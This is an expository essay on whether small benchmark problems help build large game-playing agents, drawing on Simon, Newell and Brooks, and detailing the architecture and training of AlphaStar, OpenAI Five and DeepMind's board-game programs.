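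A similar argument applies to a test such as Two-Bridge, which leaves out everything except fighting. In a battle lasting a few seconds, the rest of a StarCraft II game has little effect, because new soldiers take time to build and to arrive. The economy matters mainly through the number and type of soldiers already there. Over ten minutes, the economy and the fighting affect each other much more. Players choose soldiers to counter what the opponent has, and they can lose a battle and with it the workers who would have paid for the next army. So results from small battles are better evidence about how an agent fights than about whether it should fight.

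Simon also used the example of a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A thief trying the 100¹⁰ combinations blindly would need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and clicks whenever one dial is right, the thief can set each dial separately and needs only about 500 attempts. A benchmark result for one component would be as useful as a click if the best version of that component did not depend on the others. In a learning agent it may depend on them, since a larger memory, for instance, might need a different training method.

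Simon thought nearly decomposable systems were common in nature and society, but acknowledged that people might notice them more because other complex systems are too hard to understand. *Simon on complexity* (2013), a discussion of Simon's work in relation to social science, judges this account significantly incomplete given later research on complex adaptive systems. In such systems, many actors adjust to one another, as agents do in self-play. When one agent changes its strategy, the best strategy for its opponents can also change, so studying each agent separately may miss much of what matters.

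### Two components, then ten

Researchers can go wrong when they guess how components combine. In an invented example, an agent wins 20% of its games with neither component, 40% with component A, and 35% with component B. A adds 20 points and B adds 15, so adding both gains to the original 20% gives a prediction of 55% for an agent with both.

The true figure could be higher. Suppose A makes the agent scout the enemy's base and B makes it remember what it has seen. Each helps a little on its own, but together they let the agent plan against the enemy's army, and it wins 75% of its games. The figure could also be lower. If A and B are defences against the same early attack, the second adds little once the agent has the first, and the agent with both might win 42%.

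The *interaction* is the difference between the true figure and the sum:

interaction = P(A and B) − P(A) − P(B) + P(neither),

where P is the percentage of games won. The table also shows what an ablation would find if it removed one component from the complete agent.

| Case | Wins with both | Interaction | Loss from removing A | Loss from removing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains simply add | 55% | 0 | 20 points | 15 points |
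| Scouting and memory | 75% | +20 | 40 points | 35 points |
| Two similar defences | 42% | −13 | 7 points | 2 points |

Removing both defences would lower the agent's win rate by 22 points, more than half of its wins. Someone who looked only at the results of removing one at a time might conclude that neither matters much.

The meaning of "no interaction" depends on the scale used to measure the gains. If the researcher converts the percentages to Elo differences, adds the gains and converts back, the predicted win rate is 59% instead of 55%. Adding percentages can also give impossible answers. If A had raised the win rate from 20% to 70% and B had raised it from 20% to 60%, the predicted win rate with both would be 110%.

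Measuring an interaction takes many games, because chance affects all four win rates. With 100 games for each version of the agent, the margin of error on the interaction is about 18 points either way, so the researcher couldn't reliably tell the two similar defences from components whose gains add. With 10,000 games for each version, the margin falls to about 2 points. This is a strong reason to use small problems, where running that many games may be feasible.

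The number of combinations is another difficulty. Ten optional components make 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible agents, while removing one component at a time takes only ten experiments. One machine could train all 1,024 agents in 43 days if each took an hour, but would need about 118 years if each took six weeks.

Some experimental designs lie between these extremes. If interactions among three or more components are negligible, 128 well-chosen combinations are enough to estimate the effect of each component and all 45 pairwise interactions. That assumption is related to near-decomposability. On a small problem, researchers can check it by training all 1,024 agents, and then decide whether to rely on it for a large system. They would still be guessing, because components that don't interact on a small problem might interact on a large one.

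### Newell's twenty questions

Psychology had a similar problem. At a symposium in the early 1970s, the cognitive psychologist and AI pioneer Allen Newell commented on the other speakers' papers. In *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win*, Newell (1973) praised the experiments but doubted that they would ever add up to an understanding of the mind. He listed 59 phenomena psychologists had discovered and 24 either-or questions they were trying to settle, such as whether the mind processes things one at a time or in parallel. Each experiment was supposed to answer a small question, as in the game of 20 questions, but the questions were rarely settled. Psychologists had written hundreds of papers on how people report sounds they hear in both ears at once, and in 1972 an article offered yet another explanation.

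Newell blamed this partly on the lack of what programmers call a *control structure*, the rules that determine which operation comes next. To work out what a program can do, one has to know how its language handles order, repetition and conditions, as well as which operations it provides, such as addition and sine. Psychologists were studying operations such as storing or comparing items without a model of how the mind puts them in sequence, so there was always another possible account of how people had done a task.

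People also use different methods for the same task, and averaging their results hides this. In one experiment presented at the symposium, people said how many dots they saw, and each extra dot seemed to add 66 milliseconds. When the experimenter looked only at trials in which one particular person didn't move their eyes, the figure fell to 25 milliseconds.

Newell's argument counts against the premise that knowing the components helps people guess how to combine them. Even if a hundred papers each showed that some component helps in some small game, researchers might still not know when those components would help in a larger agent. The warning about averages also applies, because an agent may have a good win rate in Two-Bridge after learning only to run for the beacon, which would be of little use in the full game.

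The best reply begins with an exception Newell made for AI. He thought work in AI did accumulate, because new programs kept appearing that did everything their predecessors did and more. A program has to run, so its makers can't leave out the control structure. Game researchers have an advantage over psychologists because they build their agents and can read the code. The advantage is smaller with neural networks, because the code determines how the parts connect but training determines how the agent uses them. Two agents with the same components may therefore play by different methods.

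Newell also suggested remedies, one of which was to choose a single complex task, such as chess, and design all the small studies so that together they explain it. A thesis by Donald Dansereau on mental arithmetic came close to this. Dansereau built a model of how people do calculations such as 17 × 638 in their heads. The model had half a dozen or more unknown quantities, such as the time needed to move a number in memory. Separate small experiments supplied these quantities, and the model then predicted performance on the whole task. Small studies are much more useful when researchers have an explicit model of how the parts combine, because a wrong prediction then means there is an error in the model or the measurements.

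Another remedy was to build one program that performs many small tasks. According to a 2015 Mind Hacks post with the same title as Newell's paper, this idea led to Soar, a general problem-solving system that Newell worked on until 1992. The equivalent in game AI is to run the same agent on every test in a benchmark without adjusting it for each one.

Whitman Richards of MIT gave a more optimistic reply in *How to Play Twenty Questions with Nature and Win* (1982). He argued that a few simple questions can take a perceptual system surprisingly far in classifying objects, because natural laws limit what the objects can be like. His argument supports Volz and Naujoks's case only where similar limits exist. A game's rules limit which positions can occur, but not how an agent's memory will interact with its training method.

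### Brooks and the wrong pieces

Newell worried that nobody knew how to put the pieces together, but Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, doubted that researchers even had the right pieces. In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), Brooks complained that AI had retreated into specialised subproblems in the hope that the solutions would one day fit together. He called human-level intelligence "too complex and little understood" for anyone to divide correctly at that time (quoted in Jordanous, *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, 2020). He added that even with the right pieces, nobody would know the right interfaces between them.

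This challenges the premise that solutions consist of components, at least components that researchers can identify in advance. It also makes guesses about how to combine them less credible. An interface that seems obvious on a small problem may be wrong for a large one, and every component built to fit it would then need changing.

Brooks had a related objection to simplified worlds. Engineers working in one can build a part that depends on its simplifications without noticing. Other parts then adapt to that part, until the whole system depends on the simplifications. This could happen in Two-Bridge, where agents see the whole map and a planning component can therefore rely on complete information. A better memory alone wouldn't make such an agent work in the full game, because its planner would never have had to deal with uncertainty.

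One reply is that Brooks was writing about human intelligence, which nobody designed, while Volz and Naujoks are writing about programs whose makers choose the components. Those makers need only a division of intelligence that works well enough to produce a strong player, not the one correct division. Brooks also limited his claim to the knowledge of the time, and researchers can learn which divisions work by trying them. This reply is convincing for components such as search methods, which people write and can swap. It is less convincing for skills that arise inside a network during training, where researchers face something closer to Brooks's original problem.

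Brooks himself worked in small steps, building his robots' behaviour in layers. The first layer kept the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and another made it head for distant places. Each step produced a complete robot that sensed and acted in the real world, and Brooks tested it there before adding more. By this standard, a small but complete game is a better test than an isolated subproblem such as path-finding, because the game requires the agent to observe, decide and act.

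Researchers can also partly answer the objection about simplified worlds by removing the simplifications one at a time. Volz and Naujoks recommend using tasks that can be scaled within the same game and studying how algorithms perform as the problems grow. In Two-Bridge, a researcher could hide part of the map, then add more soldiers, and then let the agents build. If an agent lost its lead over its rivals when part of the map was hidden, the researcher would learn that the lead depended on seeing the whole map before running more expensive experiments.

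## What AlphaStar is made of

DeepMind published enough detail for others to check Volz and Naujoks's example. Vinyals and colleagues describe AlphaStar as a combination of new and existing general-purpose techniques. Some are parts of the network that plays the game, and others were used to train it. Researchers first developed many of the existing techniques for problems unrelated to StarCraft, such as translating sentences or solving geometric puzzles.

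To follow one decision through the network, suppose AlphaStar has three soldiers near the middle of the map and is about to send them to attack an enemy building.

### What the network receives

At each step the network receives a list of up to 512 units and buildings, a map, and some general facts about the game. Each entry in the list gives the type, owner, position, health and other attributes of one unit or building. The map is a 128 by 128 grid with several layers, which record features such as terrain height, what is currently visible and where players can build. The general facts include the agent's race, resources and upgrades, and the time elapsed.

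Enemy units appear in the list only if the agent's own units can see them. For those outside the agent's camera view, the list gives only a few basic facts, such as owner and position. But the list also includes facts that a human player has to infer or remember, such as the armour upgrades of a visible enemy, and the agent never has to recognise a unit from its picture. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) tried to rebuild the system on an ordinary computer. Their paper, *An Introduction of mini-AlphaStar*, notes that in the original 2017 software an agent had to select a unit by its position on the screen before giving it an order, which made learning much harder.

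### Units, map and memory

The list of units goes into a *Transformer*, a type of network that works by *self-attention*. Self-attention updates the description of each unit using the descriptions of the others, with more weight on the ones that matter to it. For every unit *i* the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The weight that unit *i* gives to unit *j* is

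wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d),

where d is the length of the queries and keys, and the sum runs over all units *m*. The new description of unit *i* is the weighted sum of the values, Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ.

Leaving everything else on the map aside, suppose one soldier's scores (the numbers inside the exponentials) are 2 for the enemy building, 1 for another soldier and 0 for a distant worker. The weights are then 67%, 24% and 9%, so the soldier's new description depends mainly on the building. The queries and keys come from parameters the network learned in training, so no programmer decided that buildings should matter to soldiers.

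A full list has 512 × 512, or 262,144, such pairs. AlphaStar repeats the calculation in three layers, according to *Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2024), a paper about protecting computer networks that discusses how AlphaStar handles lists of objects.

AlphaStar uses a Transformer to process the units in the game. Researchers at Google introduced the Transformer in 2017 for translation, where it relates each word in a sentence to the others. DeepMind compares this part of AlphaStar to "relational deep reinforcement learning", a method that its researchers had already tried in 2018 on an artificial puzzle and on StarCraft II mini-games. The Transformer is fairly easy to replace. In *Perceiver IO* (2021), researchers swapped it for a more general network and, after only three experimental runs, reached the same 87% win rate with about 3.5 times less computation.

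The Transformer describes each unit well, but it receives the unit's position only as numbers in a list. *Scatter connections* join the units to the map by shortening each unit's description to 32 numbers and writing them into the map cell where the unit stands. The cell under the enemy building then holds both the terrain and a learned description of the building. Vinyals and colleagues present scatter connections as new.

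A *convolutional network* processes the combined map. It slides small filters over the map, combining each cell with its neighbours, and shrinks the map in three steps from 128 by 128 cells to 16 by 16. Its layers follow the design of the residual network, or ResNet, which researchers at Microsoft developed in 2015 to recognise objects in photographs. In this design, each layer adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it.

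The network then joins its summaries of the units, the map and the general facts into one long list of numbers, and passes this to a *long short-term memory* (LSTM). An LSTM carries information from one step to the next in memory cells. At step *t* each cell changes by the rule

cₜ = fₜ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ gₜ,

where gₜ is new information, and fₜ and iₜ are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old content to keep and how much of the new to add. If fₜ stays at 1 and iₜ at 0, the cell keeps its content indefinitely. If fₜ stays at 0.99, about 37% of the content remains after 100 steps. The network computes both numbers afresh at every step, so it can learn to keep some facts and let others fade. When an enemy army walks out of sight, it disappears from the list of units, and the LSTM is the part that can preserve a trace of it.

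Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the LSTM in 1997 and tested it on small artificial tasks, such as adding two marked numbers from a long sequence. AlphaStar's version has three layers of 384 cells, according to Yekun's *Deciphering AlphaStar on StarCraft II* (2019). An agent may not need an LSTM at every stage of training. In *AlphaStar Unplugged*, Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023) trained an improved version of AlphaStar's network to imitate human games and found that it played better with no memory than with an LSTM.

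### Choosing an action in steps

The network cannot score every possible action, because there are roughly 10²⁶ of them at each step. Even a much simpler case, with 20 units, 300 types of action and a grid of 65,536 target locations, would have too many combinations to score (2²⁰ × 300 × 65,536, or about 20 trillion).

AlphaStar chooses the parts of an action in sequence instead. It picks the type of action, then how long to wait before it next looks at the game, then whether to carry out the order at once or put it in a queue, then the units that should act, and finally the target. In the example it picks "attack", a delay (on average about 370 milliseconds), "at once", the three soldiers and the enemy building. Each choice becomes an input to the next, so the probability of the whole action is a product:

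π(a | s) = π(a₁ | s) × π(a₂ | a₁, s) × π(a₃ | a₁, a₂, s) × …,

where s is everything the agent has observed and done so far, and a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on are the parts of the action. In the simpler case above, this takes about 66,000 scores instead of 20 trillion, nearly all of them for the target location. The technical term for such a policy is *auto-regressive*. Language models produce text in the same way, one word at a time, and Vinyals and colleagues trace the method to a 2010 language model for speech recognition. The StarCraft II agents of 2017, which played mini-games, already used it.

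An ordinary network has a fixed number of outputs, which makes selecting units awkward because their number keeps changing. AlphaStar uses a *pointer network*, whose output is a position in its own input list. It computes a query from the choices made so far, scores each unit by comparing the query with that unit's key, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one unit. It then updates the query and draws again, up to 64 times. In the example, drawing the first soldier makes the network more likely to draw the two beside it.

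Instead of drawing units one after another, a network could decide on each unit separately. *TStarBot-X* (2020), a paper on another StarCraft II agent, tried this before DeepMind released the details of AlphaStar. The agent often missed a few of the units it should have selected, as one would expect from independent decisions. If an agent independently selects each of ten soldiers with a probability of 95%, it selects all ten only 60% of the time.

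Oriol Vinyals, who later led the AlphaStar project, introduced pointer networks with two colleagues in 2015. They tested the networks on geometric puzzles. In one, the network received a set of points and had to list those that a rubber band stretched around them all would touch. In another, it had to find a short round trip through all the points. The answer to each puzzle is a selection from a list of varying length. AlphaStar also had to make such selections, though the puzzles otherwise have little in common with StarCraft.

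If the target is a unit, the network chooses it in much the same way. If it is a place, the network enlarges the 16 by 16 map in four steps to a 256 by 256 grid and samples one cell.

AlphaStar's full network has 139 million weights, but only 55 million are used during play. Most of the others evidently belong to the parts that estimate the agent's chances of winning, which are needed only for training. Other researchers have since reused the overall design. DI-star, the StarCraft II agent that *TacticCraft* (2025) builds on, also has encoders for its observations, an LSTM and a series of outputs for the parts of an action.

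### Learning from human games

Training began with imitation. DeepMind used 971,000 recorded games by players rated above 3,500, the top 22%, to train each race's network to predict what the human did at every step. If the network gave the human's choice a probability of p, its error was −log p, which is 0.69 for a probability of 50% and 4.6 for 1%. Training adjusted the weights to minimize the total error.

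DeepMind then continued training on only 16,000 games, all wins by players rated above 6,200. The resulting agents could build every unit in the game and were already better than 84% of ranked players. AlphaGo had started in a similar way, by imitating 160,000 games by strong Go players before improving through self-play (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2021, *AI in Human-computer Gaming*). Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games.

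Vinyals and colleagues also used imitation to choose and tune the parts of the network, judging them by how well they performed at this stage, before any reinforcement learning. According to Yekun, they did this because imitation is simpler to evaluate than a league of learning agents, and a design that is good for one is likely to be good for the other. DeepMind therefore used a less demanding problem to choose components for a more demanding one, although both involved the full game.

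AlphaStar needed human games, unlike AlphaGo Zero, because StarCraft strategies take so long to show results. For example, if an agent that has learned to fight well with ground units tries building aircraft, it will at first use them badly and lose more games, so reinforcement learning will return it to ground units. It would have to take thousands of correct steps in a row by chance to discover that aircraft can be worth building.

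DeepMind's answer was to extract a summary of the player's strategy, called *z*, from each human game. It records the first 20 units and buildings that the player made, in order, and which units, buildings and upgrades the player had during the game. The network receives z as an extra input, so its policy is π(a | s, z). In imitation, it learns what a human following that strategy would do next. (In 10% of cases DeepMind set z to zero, so that the network also learned to play without instructions.)

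During reinforcement learning, the main agents received a z from a randomly chosen human game and earned extra reward for following it. The reward for construction order depended on the *edit distance*, the number of changes needed to turn one sequence into another. If the human built a worker, a barracks, another worker and a factory, and the agent left out the barracks, the distance is 1. The reward for the other facts depended on the *Hamming distance*, the number of entries that differ between two lists. Each kind of reward applied only a quarter of the time. On Battle.net, AlphaStar played without any z. Vinyals and colleagues compare the idea to earlier work in which agents learned their rewards from human preferences, but choosing the statistics required knowledge of StarCraft.

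### Learning from wins and losses

In reinforcement learning, AlphaStar's main reward was the result of the game (1, 0 or −1), with no discount. It used an *actor–critic* method, similar to one that DeepMind had tested on Atari games in 2016. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a *value function*, V(s, z), which predicts the final result from the current situation. If a game goes better than the critic predicted, training makes the actions that led to the improvement more likely. The critic also receives the opponent's observations, which makes its predictions more reliable. AlphaStar uses the critic only in training, so this extra information gives it no unfair advantage when it plays.

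Each agent played 16,000 games at once, while a separate group of processors updated its weights. By the time a game reached those processors, the policy had changed, so the agent was always learning from games that a slightly older version had played. *V-trace* corrects for this. It weights each action by

ρ = min(π_new / π_old, 1),

where π_new and π_old are the probabilities that the new and old policies give to the action. If the old policy chose an action 20% of the time and the new one would choose it 10% of the time, the action counts half. If the new one would choose it 40% of the time, it counts fully but no more than that.

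DeepMind introduced V-trace in 2018, testing it on Atari games and three-dimensional maze tasks. It worked less well in StarCraft II. To learn from events several steps ahead, V-trace multiplies the weights of the steps in between, so ten weights of 0.8 leave 11% of the signal. Many different StarCraft actions also have the same effect. For example, selecting the same three soldiers in a different order can change an action's probability without changing what happens. Vinyals and colleagues reduced the problem by correcting the type of action, the delay and the remaining choices separately. They also used V-trace only for the policy.

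For the critic they used *TD(λ)*, which has no such correction. It trains each prediction towards a mixture of the next prediction and what happened later:

Gₜ = rₜ + (1 − λ) V(sₜ₊₁, z) + λ Gₜ₊₁,

where rₜ is the reward at step *t* and λ is a number from 0 to 1. Suppose the critic's next prediction is 0.4 and the agent goes on to win, so that Gₜ₊₁ is 1. With λ = 0.8 and no reward at this step, the target is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 1, or 0.88. Richard Sutton introduced the method in 1988 with an extremely small example. A walker moves left or right at random along five positions, and the program learns to predict at which end it will leave. Using TD(λ) without correction makes AlphaStar's critic somewhat biased, but also less erratic.

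The third method, *upgoing policy update* or UPGO, was new. Its purpose is to learn from good stretches of play even if the agent made a mistake later. It replaces the final result with an "upgoing return":

Gᵁₜ = rₜ + Gᵁₜ₊₁ if Q(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁, z) ≥ V(sₜ₊₁, z),

Gᵁₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁, z) otherwise.

AlphaStar estimates the value of taking action aₜ as Q(sₜ, aₜ, z) = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁, z), where V is the critic's prediction. The return Gᵁₜ includes rewards from later steps as long as the following actions are at least as good as the critic predicted. At the first action that is worse than predicted, the sum ends with the critic's prediction from just before that action. AlphaStar then updates the policy in the direction ρₜ (Gᵁₜ − V(sₜ, z)) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ, z), where ∇ log π is the change in the weights that makes the action more likely.

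In an invented four-step game, the critic's predictions are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and then the agent loses. The third action is a blunder, because the prediction falls after it. The last two columns show how strongly each method would encourage (+) or discourage (−) each action.

| Action | Prediction before it | Upgoing return | Using UPGO | Using only the final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | +0.4 | −1.1 |
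| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | +0.2 | −1.3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.5 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −1 | −1.2 | −1.2 |

UPGO encourages the two good actions even though the agent lost the game. It resembles self-imitation learning, a 2018 method, tested mainly on Atari games, in which an agent repeats its own past successes. But UPGO depends on the critic's predictions. If they had risen for no good reason, UPGO would have encouraged two useless actions.

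Throughout this stage, training also penalized AlphaStar whenever its action probabilities differed from those of the imitation policy. This stopped it from losing human strategies that it wasn't currently using. The penalty is a form of *policy distillation*, in which one network learns to reproduce the probabilities of another. In 2015, DeepMind researchers used distillation to combine several Atari players in one network or to make a single player smaller. Vinyals and colleagues list the use of distillation with an imitation policy as one of their new components.

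### The league

An agent also needs opponents. In self-play, it can cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. *Fictitious self-play* avoids this by pitting the agent against all its earlier versions, each with an equal chance of being chosen. The mathematician George Brown proposed the idea in 1951 as a way of solving games on paper. In 2015 Johannes Heinrich, Marc Lanctot and David Silver turned it into a learning method and tested it on small poker games, including one with a six-card deck. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average of the strategies approaches an equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy.

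DeepMind found that fictitious self-play wasn't enough to produce strong StarCraft II agents. One reason is that it wastes many games on opponents that the agent already beats almost every time. AlphaStar therefore uses *prioritised fictitious self-play*, in which agent A meets opponent B with probability

f(P[A beats B]) / Σ_C f(P[A beats C]),

where the sum runs over all candidate opponents C, and f turns a win rate x into a weight. The usual choice is f(x) = (1 − x)ᵖ, which favours the hardest opponents, and more so for larger p. Vinyals and colleagues don't give p in their paper, but Liu and colleagues use a square for the main agents in their reconstruction. The alternative, f(x) = x(1 − x), favours opponents of similar strength.

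Suppose an agent has three possible opponents, which it beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. The weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64 with (1 − x)², and dividing each by their sum, 0.90, gives the chances below. The weights are 0.09, 0.25 and 0.16 with x(1 − x).

| Agent's win rate against the opponent | Equal chances | Chance with (1 − x)² | Chance with x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 1% | 18% |
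| 50% | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% | 32% |

The difference grows with the number of opponents. Consider an agent that faces 900 saved players and beats 899 of them in 95% of games, but the last in only 20%. If all were equally likely to be chosen, the agent would meet the last one once in 900 games and could ignore it with little effect on its overall win rate. With (1 − x)², it meets that opponent in about 22% of games. The (1 − x)² rule is less useful when an opponent is so strong that the agent almost always loses and learns little, so AlphaStar switches to x(1 − x) for struggling agents.

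Better sampling helps only if the pool contains opponents worth training against, so DeepMind trained agents with different roles. The *main agents*, one for each race, are the ones DeepMind wanted to make strong. They play 35% of their games against the current main agents, 50% against all saved players, and 15% against main agents they can no longer beat and past main exploiters. The league saves a frozen copy of each main agent every two billion steps, roughly twice a day.

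*Main exploiters* train only against main agents, to find their weaknesses. An exploiter doesn't have to be good at StarCraft in general, and may know only one early attack, provided that the main agent has no defence against it. DeepMind compares this to a player who improves by practising with a friend whose job is to expose flaws, not to beat everyone. The league saves a main exploiter when it beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after four billion steps. The exploiter is then reset to the imitation policy so that it can look for a different weakness.

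*League exploiters* look for strategies that no player in the league can beat. They train against all saved players. A copy of an exploiter is saved to the league when it beats each of them in more than 70% of games, or after two billion steps. The exploiter then has a 25% chance of being reset to the imitation policy.

The exploiters added the kind of variety DeepMind wanted. Vinyals and colleagues counted about three million rock-paper-scissors cycles among the saved players that involved at least one exploiter, and only about 200 that involved main agents alone.

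The league had twelve learning agents: three main agents, three main exploiters and six league exploiters. They trained for 44 days and produced almost 900 saved players. Each agent used 32 of Google's TPUs, chips designed for neural networks, so the whole league used 384. A single chip would have needed about 46 years for the same work. At about 50,000 steps per second, each agent processed about 190 billion steps, or about 2.3 trillion across the league. Training used each recorded step twice, so the agents played just over a trillion steps, in line with the estimate that Panda and colleagues cite. Liu and colleagues kept AlphaStar's structure but used smaller settings. Their code ran as expected, but they admit that the final performance was "not ideal".

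### Where the components came from

AlphaStar combines earlier methods, which supports the premise that people build solutions to large problems out of components. It also gives some support to the value of small problems, because the LSTM, the pointer network, TD(λ) and fictitious self-play were all first tested on problems that were tiny compared with StarCraft II. The Transformer and the residual network are weaker examples, because they were first used for translation and recognising photographs, which were already large practical problems.

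Most of the components that DeepMind had to invent were for training. In the network, only the scatter connections were new. For training, DeepMind had to change V-trace to handle the number of possible actions and find a new way of choosing opponents in fictitious self-play. The exploiters had no direct counterpart in earlier work. The closest examples that Vinyals and colleagues mention are a general method for training against a growing set of strategies and a group of agents that learned to play Capture the Flag together. Someone who knew only the small tests would have had a good list of parts for the network, but not a complete method for training it.

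The list below includes only components that DeepMind kept, so it cannot show how often methods that work on small problems also work on large ones.

| Component | Origin and early test problem | Role in AlphaStar |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017, translation | Relates units to one another |
| Residual network | 2015, photographs | Processes the map |
| Scatter connections | New | Place descriptions of units on the map |
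| LSTM | 1997, artificial memory tasks | Carries information between steps |
| Auto-regressive policy | Language models, including one from 2010 for speech recognition | Splits an action into a sequence of choices |
| Pointer network | 2015, geometric puzzles | Selects units |
| Imitation before reinforcement learning | Used in AlphaGo, 2016 | Provides a starting policy |
| Strategy statistic z | New choice of statistics, related to work on human preferences | Keeps strategies varied |
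| Actor–critic learning | 2016 version, Atari | Improves the policy from results |
| V-trace | 2018, Atari and 3D mazes | Corrects for games played by older policies |
| TD(λ) | 1988, a random walk | Trains the critic |
| UPGO | New, similar to self-imitation learning | Learns from good stretches of play |
| Penalty for departing from the imitation policy | New use of policy distillation (2015, Atari) | Prevents forgetting of human strategies |
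| Fictitious self-play | 1951 theory, then small poker games in 2015 | Avoids going round in circles |
| Prioritised choice of opponents | New | Concentrates practice on useful opponents |
| Main and league exploiters | New | Expose weaknesses |

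## In what sense AlphaStar is end-to-end

Vinyals and colleagues call AlphaStar an "end-to-end learning approach", though the list of its components has sixteen entries. Volz and Naujoks write that complex problems rarely have end-to-end solutions, and they cite AlphaStar as an example of many components working together. The two statements are compatible because they use "end-to-end" in different senses.

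### Three meanings

In *joint training*, developers adjust every part of a network together, according to how good its final output was. Suppose a network has two parts, *g* and *f*, and turns an observation x into the action f(g(x)). If L is the error and w is a weight inside *g*, the training signal for w is

∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂f × ∂f/∂g × ∂g/∂w.

Each factor measures how much a small change in one quantity changes the next. The middle factor depends on *f*, so what *g* learns depends on how *f* currently uses *g*'s output. AlphaStar's network learns in this way, which is what Vinyals and colleagues mean by "end-to-end". When the agent loses a battle, training changes both the weights that selected the soldiers and the weights that described them. No engineer specified what the Transformer should pass to the LSTM.

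AlphaStar's "building blocks" are designs, so another team can reuse the design of its pointer network but probably not the trained weights. The parts adapted to one another during training, and those weights depend on the LSTM's particular outputs. Joint training covers only the network. The rule for choosing opponents and the filter that limits AlphaStar to 22 actions in five seconds are ordinary code.

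A system can also be end-to-end because researchers *test it on the whole task*. AlphaStar passes here too, since it played complete games on the official server with no simplified rules. (It played on only four of the seven maps then in use, because Blizzard changed the selection a few weeks before the test and DeepMind didn't retrain.)

Finally, an end-to-end solution can mean *a single method* rather than a combination of separate techniques. AlphaStar is not end-to-end in this sense, because it needed imitation, three different update rules, strategies taken from human games and a league of specialised opponents. This is the only sense in which Volz and Naujoks are right about AlphaStar.

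### StarCraft bots with separate modules

Most earlier StarCraft programs were made of separate parts that weren't trained jointly. A typical design might have one module that decides what to build, another that assigns workers and a third that controls soldiers in battle, with hand-written rules for passing requests between them. Vinyals and colleagues say that most bots for the original StarCraft combine rules with techniques such as search, simulation and choosing build orders from data. Researchers studied many of these subproblems separately, often in small environments.

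Small tests are most useful for this kind of "divide and conquer" design. If a programmer finds a better way to control soldiers, the new module can replace the old one without any change to the economy module. Some developers also replaced the rules in their bots with learned components one at a time, and *Modular Architecture for StarCraft II with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports competitive agents that combine human knowledge with deep reinforcement learning.

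None of these bots had beaten a professional, or even a strong casual player, when AlphaStar appeared. Some failed despite taking tens of thousands of actions per minute or seeing the whole map at once. That is a poor record for modular design, but modularity wasn't necessarily the cause, because the bots' developers had far less computing power than DeepMind.

### OpenAI Five

OpenAI's Dota 2 program comes closer than AlphaStar to a single method but is less end-to-end in the other two senses. Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five players. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and each team tries to destroy the other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a network with 159 million weights, 84% of them in one LSTM layer. Five copies of the network, with the same weights, control a team's five heroes.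 Each copy receives about 16,000 numbers describing the game and chooses an action on every fourth frame.

OpenAI trained the network with an existing actor–critic algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which discourages large changes in the policy. PPO makes successful actions more likely, but only up to a limit. With a limit of 20%, an action that started with a 10% probability gains nothing more from an update once it reaches 12%. The agent played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. It had no league and did not begin by imitating people. Berner and colleagues attribute the success mainly to scale, with ten months of training and up to three million steps of play in each update.

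OpenAI Five also relied on hand-written scripts, which bought items, chose which abilities to improve, decided which items to keep ready and steered the courier that delivers purchases. A separate program picked the heroes. It looked up the network's predicted chance of winning for each of the 4,900,896 possible pairs of teams, then searched for the pick with the best chance against the opponent's strongest replies. OpenAI also simplified the game. It limited OpenAI Five to 17 of the 117 heroes, according to Berner and colleagues (VentureBeat reported 16), and removed items that let a player control several units at once.

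The scripts remained for practical reasons. Moving a decision from a script to the network took engineering work, and the agent sometimes learned so quickly to avoid a new action that it never discovered the few situations where that action helped. Once the agent was superhuman, the team saw no reason to replace the remaining scripts.

People also designed the reward, which gave 5 points for a win, 2.25 to 4.5 for destroying an enemy tower and 0.006 for each unit of gold, and subtracted 1 for a hero's death. In a small experiment, OpenAI based the reward only on winning and losing. The agent learned much more slowly but still came to play fairly well, reaching a rating of 155. On that scale, a scripted bot that can defeat beginners has about 105, and the version that beat the world champions has 254.

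OpenAI changed the network and its inputs more than twenty times during the project, each time transferring the trained weights to the new version. Afterwards it trained a second agent from scratch with the final design. This agent needed about a fifth of the computation and won more than 98% of its games against the original. Knowing the right design in advance evidently helped a great deal, as Volz and Naujoks would expect. But OpenAI had worked out much of that design during the full-scale run, not on small problems.

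### From AlphaGo to MuZero

DeepMind's board-game programs are the best-known systems that improved as their makers removed parts. AlphaGo's policy network first learned from human games and then guided a Monte Carlo tree search. Other networks and hand-designed inputs helped evaluate positions. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero learned without human games and used one network both to suggest moves and to predict the winner.

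The search in AlphaGo Zero and its successors repeatedly extends the line of play whose next move has the highest value of

Q(a) + c P(a) √N / (1 + n(a)),

where Q(a) is the average result found so far after move a, P(a) is the network's initial probability for it, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total for all moves, and c is a constant. Suppose N is 100 and c is 1. A move with Q = 0.5 and P = 0.3 that the search has tried 60 times scores 0.55. A move with Q = 0.4 and P = 0.2, tried only nine times, scores 0.60, so the search looks at this one next although its results are worse so far.

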